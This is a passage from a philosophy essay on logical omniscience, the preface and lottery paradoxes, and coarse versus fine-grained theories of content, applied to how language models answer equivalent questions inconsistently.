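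Two premises with credences of 0.95 guarantee their conclusion a credence of at least 0.90. With twenty such premises, the uncertainties add up to 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the inequality guarantees nothing. The credence in the conjunction of all twenty (the claim that every one of them is true) then depends on how the premises are related:

| Relation between the twenty claims | Credence that all are true |
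|---|---|
| Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be that one | 0 |
| The claims are independent | 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 |
| Either all are true or all are false | 0.95 |

The zero in this example follows from a general result. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, show that whenever an argument needs all of its premises, the conclusion can be as uncertain as the sum of the premises' uncertainties allows. They treat independence as an extra assumption, which needs its own evidence. It will often be a poor assumption for a language model. If a model has mistaken a mirror image for the original photograph, all of its claims about left and right may be wrong together.

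A conclusion drawn from many uncertain premises is safer when it can still hold if some of them are false. In an example from Adams and Levine, a telephone survey asks 1,000 people about their party, and 629 say they are Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on all 1,000 reports being right, whereas the conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats still holds if up to 29 of those 629 reports are wrong. If each report has a 1% chance of being wrong, the uncertainties sum to 10, which is too large to guarantee anything about the exact figure. But the expected number of errors among the 629 reports is only 6.29, so the chance of 30 or more is at most 6.29/30, or about 21%, even if the errors are not independent.

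### The preface and lottery paradoxes

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a writer who believes every statement in their new book. Readers have found mistakes in the writer's earlier books, so the writer also believes, and admits in the preface, that the new book contains at least one false statement. Each belief seems reasonable, but the writer knows they cannot all be true.

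Suppose the book contains sixty independent claims, the writer has a credence of 0.95 in each, and the writer believes whatever has a credence of at least 0.95. The writer's credence that all sixty are true is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046. The credence that at least one is false is about 0.954, so the writer believes that too. These credences obey the laws of probability, yet the resulting beliefs violate joint consistency and many-premise closure. They still satisfy one-premise closure, because anything that follows from a single belief has at least as high a credence as that belief.

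If the book had only twenty claims, the writer's credence that at least one was false would be about 0.64. By the same rule, the writer would withhold judgement on whether the book contained an error, and the writer's beliefs would be consistent but not closed.

Makinson tentatively concluded that each of the writer's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not, and acknowledged the unwelcome result that the writer ought to change something. It is hard to see what the writer should change. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, considers three options. Dropping the admission of error would be overconfident, and cutting every doubtful claim would leave a very short book. The writer can recheck everything, but only for as long as the effort is worthwhile. MacFarlane accepts that the writer faces a real conflict between the requirements of logic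 and those of modesty.

Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox has the same structure with exact numbers. A fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize. Ticket 1 will lose with probability 0.999999, which seems high enough to believe that it will lose, and the same is true of every other ticket. Many-premise closure then requires the belief that no ticket will win, which contradicts the rules of the lottery. The uncertainties of the million premises add up to exactly 1, and the credence in their conjunction is 0.

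Kyburg responded by giving up the principle that anyone who accepts two statements should accept their conjunction. One way to keep the principle is to require certainty for belief. But as *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* notes, this seems to leave people with too few beliefs, since they are rarely certain of anything.

In *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, Holguín (2022) keeps many-premise closure by making what someone thinks relative to a question. Asked whether ticket 7 will win in a lottery, you may think that it won't. But if you are asked which ticket will win, you have no favourite, so relative to that question you don't think that ticket 7 will lose. So there is no single question relative to which you think of each ticket that it will lose.

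Two answers can conflict in this way as well. In one of Holguín's examples, James Bond has a 40% chance of being in London and a 20% chance of being in each of Berlin, Frankfurt and Munich. The best guess about his city is London, but the best guess about his country is Germany. A model with these credences that answered each question with its best guess would contradict itself, even though its credences were coherent.

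Uncertainty can excuse only some inconsistencies. If *n* claims cannot all be true, coherent uncertainties in them must add up to at least 1, so the average credence can be at most 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two claims, 0.67 for three and 0.95 for twenty. The guesses about Bond, with credences of 0.4 and 0.6, just meet this limit. Makinson similarly suggests tolerating a known inconsistency only if it takes a large number of beliefs to produce it and removing it would have serious drawbacks. It is therefore unreasonable to require a model to accept the conjunction of a thousand answers, each of which it considers 95% likely. But its credences are incoherent if it is 95% confident that the cup is to the right of the dog and 95% confident that the dog is not to the left of the cup.

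## Coarse contents as sets of possible worlds

"The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" are necessarily equivalent, but that does not settle whether they have the same content. On the coarse account they do, because the content of a sentence is the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and both sentences are true in the same worlds.

Stalnaker, the main defender of this account, starts from the idea that to represent the world is to distinguish between possibilities. Someone who says that the cup is red separates the worlds where it is red from those where it is not, and places the actual world in the first group. Sentences that divide the worlds in the same way have the same content.

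### A belief state with four worlds

Suppose the photograph is in black and white, and the only open matters are which side of the dog the cup is on and whether the cup is red or blue. This leaves four worlds:

- *w*₁: the cup is on the right and red
- *w*₂: the cup is on the right and blue
- *w*₃: the cup is on the left and red
- *w*₄: the cup is on the left and blue

Someone who looks at the photograph can see where the cup is but not what colour it is. Their belief state is the set of worlds that their beliefs leave open, in this case {*w*₁, *w*₂}. They believe a content if it is true in every world in the belief state, disbelieve it if it is false in every one, and otherwise have no opinion on it.

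| Sentence | Worlds in which it is true | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| The cup is to the right of the dog | *w*₁, *w*₂ | belief |
| The dog is to the left of the cup | *w*₁, *w*₂ | belief |
| The cup is red | *w*₁, *w*₃ | no opinion |
| The cup is to the right of the dog or it is red | *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ | belief |
| The cup is red or it is not red | all four | belief |
| The cup is red and it is not red | none | disbelief |

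Learning something removes worlds from the belief state. Learning from a friend that the cup is red, for example, removes *w*₂ and leaves only *w*₁. A sentence that is true in every world removes nothing, so it carries no information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this applies equally to "if Rome is in Italy, Rome is in Italy" and to Fermat's Last Theorem, although its proof was major news.

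### Two derivations of closure

Closure under entailment follows directly from this definition of belief. Call the belief state S. Believing A then means that S ⊆ A (every world in S is one in which A is true), and A entails B when A ⊆ B. Therefore:

if S ⊆ A and A ⊆ B, then S ⊆ B

So anyone who believes that the cup is on the right also believes that it is on the right or red. Similarly, if S lies inside each of several propositions A₁, …, Aₙ, it lies inside the set of worlds where all of them are true, and so inside anything they jointly entail. This account therefore makes many-premise closure part of what belief is, although the preface and lottery paradoxes make such closure hard to defend as a norm.

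An opponent could reject the definition. But Speaks (2007), in *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions*, derives one-premise closure from two assumptions that do not mention belief states at all:

- *Equivalence*: anyone who believes A believes whatever is necessarily equivalent to A.
- *Distribution*: anyone who believes a conjunction believes each of its conjuncts.

Suppose A entails B. Then A is true in exactly the same worlds as "A and B", because B is true wherever A is. By Equivalence, someone who believes A also believes "A and B". By Distribution, they believe B.

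These assumptions do not yield many-premise closure, since the writer in the preface paradox satisfies both of them.

Anyone who thinks that people can miss a consequence of a single belief has to give up Equivalence or Distribution. Defenders of fine accounts give up Equivalence, and in effect Hintikka did too. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, reports that by 1975 Hintikka thought people may be unable to rule out some worlds that only look possible, because the contradictions are too well hidden. In such a world, A could be true and "A and B" false, even if B follows from A. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, keeps Equivalence and gives up Distribution. Stalnaker keeps both for any single belief state, but allows that one person may have several such states.

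### Logical omniscience

On the coarse account, a believer with one undivided belief state believes everything that follows from its beliefs. It also believes every necessary truth, because necessary truths hold in all possible worlds, including those in its belief state. It believes an impossibility only if its belief state is empty, in which case it believes everything. Philosophers call the first two results logical omniscience.

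These results are hard to accept. Speaks points out that nobody would ever have held a false mathematical belief, and that every creature with any beliefs would believe that arithmetic is incomplete, which Kurt Gödel proved only in 1931. The same problem arises for everyday beliefs. In *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal give the example of Chip, who believes that the security code on his debit card is 107. Since 107 is necessarily prime, on this view Chip must also believe that his code is prime, and even that it is the 28th prime number.

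Hintikka originally responded, in 1962, that his logic describes which positions people can defend. If someone says that they don't know a consequence of what they know, an argument they would accept could show them that it is true. Jago objects that often there is no such argument. Some entailments involve sentences too long for anyone to read, and some people reject rules of classical logic that the argument would need. Hintikka could count any valid proof as an argument, whether or not the person would accept it. But then calling someone's position indefensible only repeats that the conclusion follows from what they know.

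The account also rules out the most natural description of the model that says yes about the cup and no about the dog. The model cannot believe one content and disbelieve another, because the two sentences have the same content. A defender of the account can say instead that the model has no settled belief, that it has more than one belief state, or that it is mistaken about what one of the sentences expresses. Asking the questions repeatedly can help decide between these explanations. For instance, a mistake about the word "behind" could explain Molmo-7B-D's persistent trouble with "Is K behind F?", which does not look like indecision about where F and K are.

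### Stalnaker's argument from cause and action

Stalnaker accepts these consequences because he thinks an independent argument, based on what beliefs do, supports coarse contents. Stanley sets out the argument in two parts in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*.

The causal part is that beliefs carry information about the world under normal conditions, much as the rings of a tree indicate its age. Yablo (2011) notes in *Attitudes, the Pragmatic Theory* that whatever varies with one condition also varies with any necessarily equivalent condition. A brain state that occurs only when the cup is to the right of the dog also occurs only when the dog is to the left of the cup, so the causal connection cannot make it a belief about one condition without making it a belief about the other.

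The other part concerns action. For Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. An action that succeeds in every world where the cup is to the right of the dog also succeeds in every world where the dog is to the left of the cup, since these are the same worlds. So we can explain what people do by saying which possibilities their beliefs distinguish, without saying how they picture or describe those possibilities.

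This approach handles some cases well. Kipper and colleagues imagine a driver who swerves to avoid a moose. The driver seems to believe that the moose is larger than a golf ball, despite never having thought about it. If the driver's belief state is a set of possible worlds, it includes that belief automatically.

But people's actions sometimes depend on how they represent a possibility. Stanley quotes an example from Hartry Field. Suppose you offer someone who knows little mathematics $1,000 for a map that needs more than four colours to keep neighbouring regions different. They will start drawing maps. If you offer the money for dividing a 60-degree angle into three equal parts with only a straightedge and compass, they will do something different. Both tasks are impossible, so the desires to do them have the same coarse content, which cannot explain the difference in behaviour. Stalnaker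 could reply that the person's beliefs are partly about the words "needs more than four colours". But, as Stanley argues, we were supposed to accept such reinterpretations because the argument from action had already established coarse contents, and Field's example undermines that argument.

Soysal raises a different objection, that Stalnaker's definition gives all your beliefs the same role, since each disposes you to act in ways that would succeed if all your beliefs were true. Yet the belief that there is dessert in the fridge explains why you go to the fridge, while the belief that someone was elected president does not.

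The causal part of Stalnaker's argument carries over to a system whose only actions are sentences, provided that it receives photographs. If one of its internal states varies reliably with whether the cup is on the right, that state varies just as reliably with whether the dog is on the left. The causal part is harder to apply to a model that receives only text, because its states respond directly to words. Someone would have to specify normal conditions, perhaps that the text is true, under which those states also carry information about cups and dogs.

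The part about action is much weaker for such a system. A thirsty person who believes that the cup is on the right reaches to the right, however they would word the belief. This movement is some evidence of what the person believes that doesn't depend on any sentence. A chatbot instead says "yes" or "no" to a particular question, and whether "yes" is correct depends on what the question means as well as on where the cup is. Its answers therefore always reflect both what it takes the scene to be and what it takes the words to mean. A model that steered a robot arm towards the cup would provide better evidence for separating the two.

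### Mistakes about words

Stalnaker's reply to the problem of mathematical mistakes relies on the difference between what a sentence expresses and the fact that it expresses it. Schwarz (2026), in *Logical omniscience*, gives an everyday example. Someone walking around in a T-shirt says they don't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. They are sure it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but they don't know which temperature "50 degrees Fahrenheit" refers to. This is ignorance of a contingent fact, because people could have set up the scale differently.

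Suppose a model denies that 17 × 23 = 391. The equation is true in every world, so on the coarse account the model believes its content, as every believer does. It cannot believe the content of "17 × 23 ≠ 391", which is true in no world. Stalnaker would say the mistake is a belief about the sentence, namely that "17 × 23 = 391" expresses a falsehood. The model can believe this because the sentence does express a falsehood in some worlds, such as one where people use "×" for addition and the left side comes to 40.

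This metalinguistic reply lets the coarse account draw fine distinctions in mathematics. There is only one necessary truth, but for every sentence there is a separate contingent content, namely that the sentence expresses a necessary truth. The model can therefore accept "17 × 20 = 340" and reject "17 × 23 = 391". The distinctions may even be too fine. If the model makes the same mistake in English words and in German words, it has two different false beliefs, although Stalnaker grants that speakers of different languages can share mathematical beliefs.

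Many philosophers also find it implausible that mathematical ignorance is ignorance about language. Harte (2026), in *Math is about words, actually*, quotes Soysal's admission that there is "something very weird" about the idea. Soysal nevertheless accepts it and holds that pure mathematics conveys only linguistic information.

Stalnaker himself raised a more serious difficulty, which Soysal calls the closure problem. Suppose the model believes that every sentence in the single-digit addition and multiplication tables is true, and that the schoolbook rules of arithmetic lead from true sentences only to true ones. The rules lead from the tables to "17 × 23 = 391". It is a necessary truth that they do, so the model automatically believes it. Together, these beliefs entail that "17 × 23 = 391" is true, so by closure the model believes that the sentence is true. But according to the metalinguistic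 reply, this is exactly the belief the model lacks.

Speaks presents a related version, in which the person starts with a belief about what the sentence means. Suppose I believe that "17 × 23 = 391" means that 17 × 23 = 391. Since 17 × 23 is necessarily 391, my belief entails that the sentence is true. Stanley thinks Stalnaker can reply that I don't have this belief about meaning. I may accept the words "'17 × 23 = 391' means that 17 × 23 = 391" as true without knowing which content they express. This reply doesn't help with the rule-based version, where the model needs only to believe that certain sentences are true and that the rules preserve truth.

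Stalnaker could say that the model's beliefs about the tables and its beliefs about the rules belong to separate belief states, but Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue that even this combination of replies fails.

### Soysal's computational version

Soysal keeps the metalinguistic reply and changes the definition of belief. In her first version, someone believes that a mathematical sentence expresses a necessary truth if and only if:

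1. the sentence expresses a necessary truth in every world in their belief state, and
2. they have an algorithm that outputs "True" when somebody asks them about the sentence, using no more than a certain amount of time, attention and other resources.

Knowledge also requires the algorithm to be reliable. It may be a calculation, a search for a proof, or a search through memory.

The first condition is still closed under entailment, but the second is not. Someone may be able to recite a theory's axioms immediately but be unable to reach a difficult theorem within the limit. Their belief state rules out every possibility in which the theorem is false, so in that sense they have the information that it is true, but they don't believe it.

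The limit on resources fits language models well. Suppose a model fails to confirm that 17 × 23 = 391 when it has to answer immediately, but confirms it whenever it can write out the steps. It then has a suitable algorithm if the limit is a few hundred tokens, but not if the limit is one. Soysal accepts that different situations may call for different limits, so there need not be one correct answer to whether the model believes the sentence.

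However, the account explains failures to believe better than denials. If a model believes that the tables are true and that the rules preserve truth, then "17 × 23 = 391" is true in every world in its belief state. The model may fail the second condition and so not believe the sentence. But it can't believe that the sentence is false, because the sentence would then have to be false in all those worlds. If the model outputs "No, 17 × 23 is not 391", Soysal must say either that it has a false belief about the tables or the rules, or that its answer does not express a belief. The second option is plausible for a model that is guessing, but not for one that gives the same wrong answer every time.

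Soysal extends the account to all beliefs by linking each content to a set of tasks. Believing that there is dessert in the fridge requires an algorithm that helps you get what you want in tasks such as eating the dessert or saying where it is. This is how she gives up Distribution. If the axioms entail a theorem, then "the axioms are true" and "the axioms and the theorem are true" have the same content, and someone can believe that content by being good at tasks involving the axioms, even if they are hopeless at tasks involving the theorem. Soysal accepts that "Ola knows the basics and the theorem" can be false even though Ola knows the content that the words after "knows" express, so on her account belief reports do more than name a content.

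She leaves open which tasks go with which contents, which matters for the sentences about the cup and the dog. The two sentences have the same content, so they should have the same set of tasks. If the tasks include answering both questions, a model that gets either one wrong believes neither sentence. If they include only the question about the cup, something other than the set of worlds must determine that choice, most obviously the wording. In that case, the wording draws the distinctions for which other philosophers want finer contents.

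Kipper and colleagues, including Soysal, later proposed an account in which wording matters. What someone believes depends on how they would act in the circumstances associated with a particular sentence. Chip may say yes at once when someone lists every three-digit prime (101, 103, 107 and so on) and asks whether his code is one of those numbers, but have no quick answer when asked whether it is a three-digit prime. On this account, he believes that his code is one of those numbers but not that it is a three-digit prime, even though the two claims have the same content. The account gives up Equivalence for belief but keeps coarse contents.

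### Whether the evidence is about credences

Schwarz argues that discussions of logical omniscience often misdescribe the evidence. We observe what people say and choose. For example, they say that they don't know the 12th digit of pi, complain about their change after miscounting it, or make a bad move in chess. We don't observe that they have a credence below 1 in necessary truths, because "credence" is a theoretical term.

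Ignorance of words explains some of these cases, but Schwarz thinks the hard ones have another source. Suppose you make a move that lets your opponent checkmate you in two moves. A friend then explains why: the bishop can go here, you must reply in one of two ways, and each reply allows checkmate. You already knew that each of these moves was possible. You had all the relevant information about the board and about language, but not in the form you needed for choosing a move. Schwarz doubts it helps to say you gave some credence to an impossible world in which your move was safe, because it is unclear what that world would be like and because your problem was accessing information you already had.

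*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses Stalnaker's simple example of information without access. A machine receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Their outputs together determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on this information until someone adds a third component that combines them.

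For a language model, the observations are its answers and token probabilities, and a tester has to choose particular words for each question. If the Minimal Assent Connection gives unequal credences for the two sentences about the cup and the dog, the sentences could still have the same content. The model may have one credence about the scene and be better at using it to answer one question than the other.

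A defender of coarse contents could explain away any pair of conflicting answers this way, so the explanation needs independent support. Jiang and Zhai's queues provide some. The prompt already contained all the information about who stood where, so reasoning gave GPT-5.4 nothing new. Yet its answers to the two versions of each queue agreed far more often with reasoning, which suggests that most of the disagreement without reasoning came from failing to use information the model already had.

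## Finer contents from structure, subject matter, truthmakers or impossible worlds

On a fine account, some necessarily equivalent sentences differ in content. Jespersen and Duží give an example in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on such accounts. On the coarse account, someone who knows that the Czech Republic has more breweries than Belgium also knows that Belgium has fewer breweries than the Czech Republic, because the two claims are true in the same worlds. A defender of fine contents can say that this person knows the first claim but not the second.

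Adopting a fine account of content means rejecting Equivalence, one of the two assumptions from which Speaks derived closure. But Jespersen and Duží point out that the usual definition of a fine account is negative. According to that definition, being true in the same worlds is not enough for two sentences to share a content, but it doesn't specify what would be enough. It also leaves open when having one belief means having another. Answering these questions requires a theory of what contents are.

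### Structured propositions

On one theory, contents have parts, as sentences do. A structured proposition consists of the things that the words of a sentence stand for, in a certain arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy represents the content of "Robin loves Batman" as ⟨Robin, loving, Batman⟩. "Batman loves Robin" has a different content because the same parts are in a different order. On versions that follow Russell, the parts are the things themselves, so Robin is literally part of the content. On versions that follow Gottlob Frege, the parts are more like ways of thinking of things.

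Two sentences share a content if what they express has the same parts in the same arrangement. "2 + 2 = 4" and "3 + 3 = 6" differ in content because only the first content has the number 2 as a part. On Russell's version, "all woodchucks are woodchucks" and "all woodchucks are whistle-pigs" have the same content, because both nouns stand for the same kind of animal. Russell changed his mind about whether "to the right of" and "to the left of" stand for two relations or for one relation with no built-in direction. The sentences about the cup and the dog differ in content if there are two relations, but may have the same content if there is only one.

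Individuating contents by strict structure seems too fine-grained in some cases. "It's windy and rainy" and "it's rainy and windy" appear to have the same content, but their parts are in a different order.

Structure alone does not guarantee any closure principle, such as the principle that anyone who believes "A and B" also believes A. That A is part of the content of "A and B" is not enough to establish this, because A is also part of the content of "not A", and people who believe "not A" do not usually believe A. A defender of structured propositions can add that people who believe a conjunction also believe its parts, but this is an extra claim about believers.

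Williamson, in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, argues that an unrestricted idea of structure leads to absurdity. Suppose that a proposition's structure always determines how it was built, so that two operations give the same result only if they are the same operation applied to the same proposition. Negating twice is itself an operation, and applying it to *p* gives not-not-*p*. Negating not-*p* once gives the same result. It follows that negating twice is the same operation as negating once, and that *p* is the same proposition as not-*p*.

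Kit Fine, a leading defender of fine-grained contents, replies in *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'* that the principle should cover only basic operations, such as negation, and not operations composed of others, such as double negation. He draws an analogy with sets. We can get from Socrates to {{Socrates}} by forming a set twice, or by a single operation that does both steps at once, but nobody concludes that sets have no structure.

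The reply removes the contradiction, but it requires a list of basic operations. Williamson notes that we can define "or" using "not" and "and", or define "and" using "not" and "or", so calling only one of them basic would be arbitrary. If both are basic, "A or B" has a different content from "it is not the case that both not-A and not-B", and a language without a word for "or" cannot express the content of "A or B". Fine is inclined to count "and", "or" and "not" as basic and "neither … nor" as derived. Williamson suspects that this division only reflects which operations feel natural to us, and it is hard to see what test could show otherwise.

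### Contents with a subject matter

"2 + 2 = 4" and "equilateral triangles are equiangular" are true in the same worlds, but only the second is about triangles. Berto (2024), in *Hyperintensionality and overfitting*, distinguishes their contents by defining a content as the set of worlds in which a sentence is true together with the sentence's topic, or subject matter. Two sentences share a content if they are true in the same worlds and about the same thing.

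Write W(A) for the worlds in which A is true, T(A) for its topic, and ⊕ for the operation that merges two topics into one. The rules for topics are:

T(not A) = T(A)

T(A and B) = T(A or B) = T(A) ⊕ T(B)

The words "not", "and" and "or" add no topic of their own. "Grass is not green" is about grass, just like "grass is green", and is not about negation. The content of A includes the content of B if A entails B and the topic of B is part of the topic of A.

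If Aisha says that Midori is tall and thin, she has also said that Midori is tall, because this follows from her statement and introduces no new subject matter. But if she says only that Midori is tall, she has not said that Midori is tall or a footballer. Although this also follows, it introduces football as a new subject.

Berto extends this to belief, so that someone who believes a content also believes whatever that content includes. Anyone who believes "A and B" believes A, because thinking about the whole involves thinking about the part. But someone who believes A may not believe "A or B", because they lack a concept that B requires or are attending to something else. A person running from a predator may believe that they can jump across a stream without believing that either they can jump across it or there is life on a distant planet. The account thus lets people avoid the clutter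 that worried Harman.

On the coarse account, anyone who believes that the cup in the black-and-white photograph is to the right of the dog also believes that it is either to the right of the dog or red. On the two-part account this does not follow, because the second claim is also about colour. They do still believe that the cup is to one side of the dog, because that claim, like the first, is about where the cup is.

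On this account, Equivalence fails but Distribution holds, which blocks Speaks's derivation of closure. If A entails B, then A and "A and B" are true in the same worlds, but they differ in content whenever B has a topic that A lacks.

The account can also explain puzzling judgements about knowledge. Aisha checks a gauge that reads "empty" and comes to know that her car is out of fuel. If the car is out of fuel, then it is not the case that it has fuel and the gauge is stuck. Yet she does not seem to learn anything about whether the gauge is stuck by looking at it. On Berto's theory, the claim about the stuck gauge brings in a new topic, so her evidence that the car is out of fuel need not support it. Philosophers disagree about whether knowledge fails to extend to such consequences.

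Subject matter helps less with difficult reasoning. On a simple version of the account, someone believes a claim if it is true in every world their beliefs leave open and its topic falls within the topics they are thinking about. So they believe everything their beliefs entail on those topics. A model thinking about multiplication would automatically believe that 17 × 23 = 391, however long the calculation is. Berto explicitly distinguishes lacking a concept from being unable to complete a deduction, and topics capture only the first limitation.

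It is also unclear what topics are. One approach, which goes back to Lewis, identifies a topic with a question, and the question with a way of dividing up possible worlds. The topic of how many stars there are groups together worlds with the same number of stars. This makes topics precise, but it can't separate "Hobbes squared the circle" from "Daniel Nolan squared the circle", because neither is true in any possible world. Berto leaves topics undefined, so he can assign these sentences different topics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that such a theory doesn't specify when two simple sentences have the same topic.

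### Contents as exact verifiers

Fine's own theory, truthmaker semantics, replaces whole worlds with states, which are smaller pieces of a situation, such as Franz's napping. A state is an exact verifier of a sentence if it makes the sentence true and contains nothing irrelevant. Franz's napping is an exact verifier of "Franz is napping", but the larger state of Franz napping while Daniel plays backgammon is not, because the backgammon is irrelevant. The content of a sentence is its set of exact verifiers, and in fuller versions also the set of states that exactly make it false.

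The verifiers of a conjunction are the combinations of a verifier of each part, while a verifier of either part is enough to verify a disjunction. Fine gave an example about a boy called Johnny in a debate with Williamson in Oxford in March 2026, published as *Hyperintensionality: For or Against?* (2026). "Johnny is having ice cream" has the form P, and "Johnny is having ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate" has the form "P, or both P and Q". The two sentences are true in the same worlds, but their contents differ because the state of his having ice cream and chocolate exactly verifies only the second.

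Berto's account also separates these sentences, because only one mentions chocolate. Truthmaker accounts can draw finer distinctions. "Ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate" and "ice cream, and either chocolate or no chocolate" are both true if and only if Johnny has ice cream, and both are about ice cream and chocolate, so they have the same content on Berto's account. But the state of Johnny having ice cream exactly verifies only the first, because the second needs a state that also settles whether he has chocolate.

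Fine argues that such distinctions matter for permission. A parent tells Johnny that he may have ice cream. Johnny reasons that "ice cream" is equivalent to "ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate", and that permission to do one thing or another is permission to do either. He concludes that he may have chocolate. If the two descriptions differ in content, his first step is a mistake. Fine grants that there are arguments on the other side, and someone who prefers coarse contents could instead question whether Johnny's second step always holds.

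Closure principles for belief require a definition of when one content is part of another. A natural definition is that B is part of A if every verifier of A has a verifier of B as a part, and every verifier of B is part of some verifier of A. Then A is part of "A and B", but "A or B" is not generally part of A, because a verifier of B need not be part of any verifier of A. If believing a content involves believing its parts, these results match Berto's.

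The two accounts disagree about the claim that Ann is either at the museum or at the concert, and is not at the museum. On Berto's account, anyone who believes this claim also believes that she is at the concert, since that follows and adds no topic. Fine allows impossible states, such as a table's being both square and oval. One impossible state, Ann's both being at the museum and not being there, verifies the claim but does not have her being at the concert as a part, so the claim does not include the conclusion that she is at the concert. Excluding impossible states would restore the inference.

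### Impossible worlds

Another way to get finer contents is to keep the coarse definition but add impossible worlds, which are ways things could not have been, where some truth of logic or mathematics fails. Two sentences then share a content if they are true in the same worlds, possible and impossible. If someone's beliefs leave open a world where Fermat's Last Theorem is false, that person does not believe the theorem, even though it is true in every possible world.

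The consequences depend on which impossible worlds we allow. Suppose there is one for every set of sentences, in which exactly those sentences are true. Then "A and B" is true in some world where A is not, and someone whose beliefs leave open only that world believes "A and B" without believing A. Any set of sentences could be someone's complete set of beliefs, so no closure principle holds. No two sentences have the same content, because each is the only true sentence in some world.

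This seems too permissive, since somebody who failed to make even the simplest inferences would hardly count as believing anything. We might therefore require that whatever follows by a single obvious step from what is true in a world is also true in that world. If "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 3 = 51" are true in a world, then so is "17 × 23 = 340 + 51", and therefore so is "17 × 23 = 391". But then the last equation is true in every world where the first two are, so anyone who believes the first two believes the last.

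The same reasoning applies to a proof of a thousand steps. If the premises are true in a world, so is the result of the first step, and therefore the result of the second, and so on to the conclusion. A world that is closed under each single step is therefore closed under proofs of any length. Some complete proof systems for propositional logic have only a few simple axioms and one rule, which leads from A and "if A then B" to B. If the axioms are true in every world and every world is closed under the rule, belief is closed under the whole of propositional logic.

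To let someone believe the premises of a long proof but not its conclusion, we have to allow a world in which some step fails, although each step looks as obvious as the others. It may be better to limit the believer's reasoning than to restrict the worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites logicians who combine impossible worlds with models of reasoning as a process. If we allow every impossible world but limit the steps a believer can take, they can reach conclusions two steps away without reaching those a thousand steps away. The limit on steps then explains most of what the believer can and can't conclude, much like the limit on resources in Soysal's account.

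The table compares the constructions, assuming that on the accounts with topics and verifiers belief passes to the parts of a content.

| Contents | Do "A and B" and "B and A" share a content? | From "A and B" to A | From A to "A or B", where B has a new topic | From "A or B, and not A" to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of possible worlds | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Structured propositions | no | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
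| Worlds with a topic | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Exact verifiers, including impossible states | yes | yes | no | no |
| All impossible worlds | no | no | no | no |
| Worlds that respect obvious steps | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument from negation against all fine contents. Suppose C and D are different but necessarily equivalent. The negation of C is the proposition that is true exactly when C is false, and likewise for D. Since C and D are false in the same cases, they have the same negation. The negation of that shared proposition should be both C and D, so C and D are the same proposition, contrary to the supposition. A defender of fine contents has to deny that only one proposition is true exactly when C is false. Berto can do this, since the negations of C and D keep their separate topics, but he then needs a rule for negation that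 covers more than truth and falsity.

### Fine and Williamson on language and the world

In the March 2026 debate, Williamson defended coarse contents as simple, well understood and known to be consistent. He worried mainly that finer ones project features of our language onto the world. He began with an argument that seems to support fine contents. "The statement that grass is green is true because grass is green" sounds right, while "Grass is green because the statement that grass is green is true" sounds wrong. But "grass is green" and "the statement that grass is green is true" are necessarily equivalent. If they had the same content, it should make no difference which one came after "because".

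Williamson then gave a case in which the same kind of reasoning goes wrong. "Furze" and "gorse" are two words for the same shrub. "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" sounds true, while "furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze" sounds false. But the sentences differ only by a synonym, so they mean the same thing and must have the same truth value. Williamson argues that we judge "A because B" by asking whether B would be a helpful answer to the question "Why A?". "Furze is gorse" is helpful and "furze is furze" is not, but only because the words differ. The same rule of thumb may be misleading us about grass.

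Williamson said the same about subject matter. "Mary is guilty or not guilty" seems to be about Mary, and "John is guilty or not guilty" about John. In his view, people and sentences are about things, but these two sentences express the same necessary truth.

Fine replied that projection means confusing how something is said with what is said, and that his ice cream example doesn't do this. The two sentences about Johnny relate to different possible facts. Even if facts that must occur together are the same fact, a sentence can have several facts that would each make it true. For example, either rain or wind could make "It's rainy or windy" true. Similarly, either Mary's being guilty or her not being guilty makes the sentence about Mary true, and both facts concern Mary.

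For the furze case, Fine proposed a test that removes the influence of the words. He considers the plant X, which is furze, and the plant Y, which is gorse, and asks whether X is as prickly as Y because X is Y. Presumably it is not, since X and Y are one plant, and the explanation would be only that something is like itself because it is itself, so the apparent difference disappears. But for the proposition *p* that it is raining, it still sounds right to say that *p* is true because *p*. Fine also believes that "furze" and "gorse" can have the same meaning while the pair "furze" and "gorse" differs in meaning from the pair "furze" and "furze", but the test does not depend on this more controversial view.

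The test shows that Williamson's two cases are less alike than they appear. It doesn't show that our judgement about truth is correct, because removing the difference between two names leaves other influences on what sounds like a good explanation.

Williamson also objected that truthmaking works well only for a few kinds of sentence. A true disjunct makes a disjunction true, but it is less clear what makes it true that there are no dragons. In the second part of the debate, Fine suggested noting of each thing in the universe that it is not a dragon, then adding that these are all the things there are. Williamson replied that this addition, that there is nothing else, is another claim of the kind they were trying to explain. Fine offered a version of the theory in which a truthmaker only has to guarantee the truth of the sentence, without explaining it. But guaranteeing is a matter of what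 is true in every possible world, and Williamson objected that Fine had presented truthmaking as independent of possibility and necessity.

Fine gave a more modest answer when a student asked about "it's not raining". In a theory of meaning, he accepts that the negative fact that it is not raining makes the sentence true, without supposing that reality ultimately contains negative facts. This is a reasonable way to describe language, but it weakens his suggestion that distinctions between sentences come from differences between facts in the world.

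### Whether fine theories overfit

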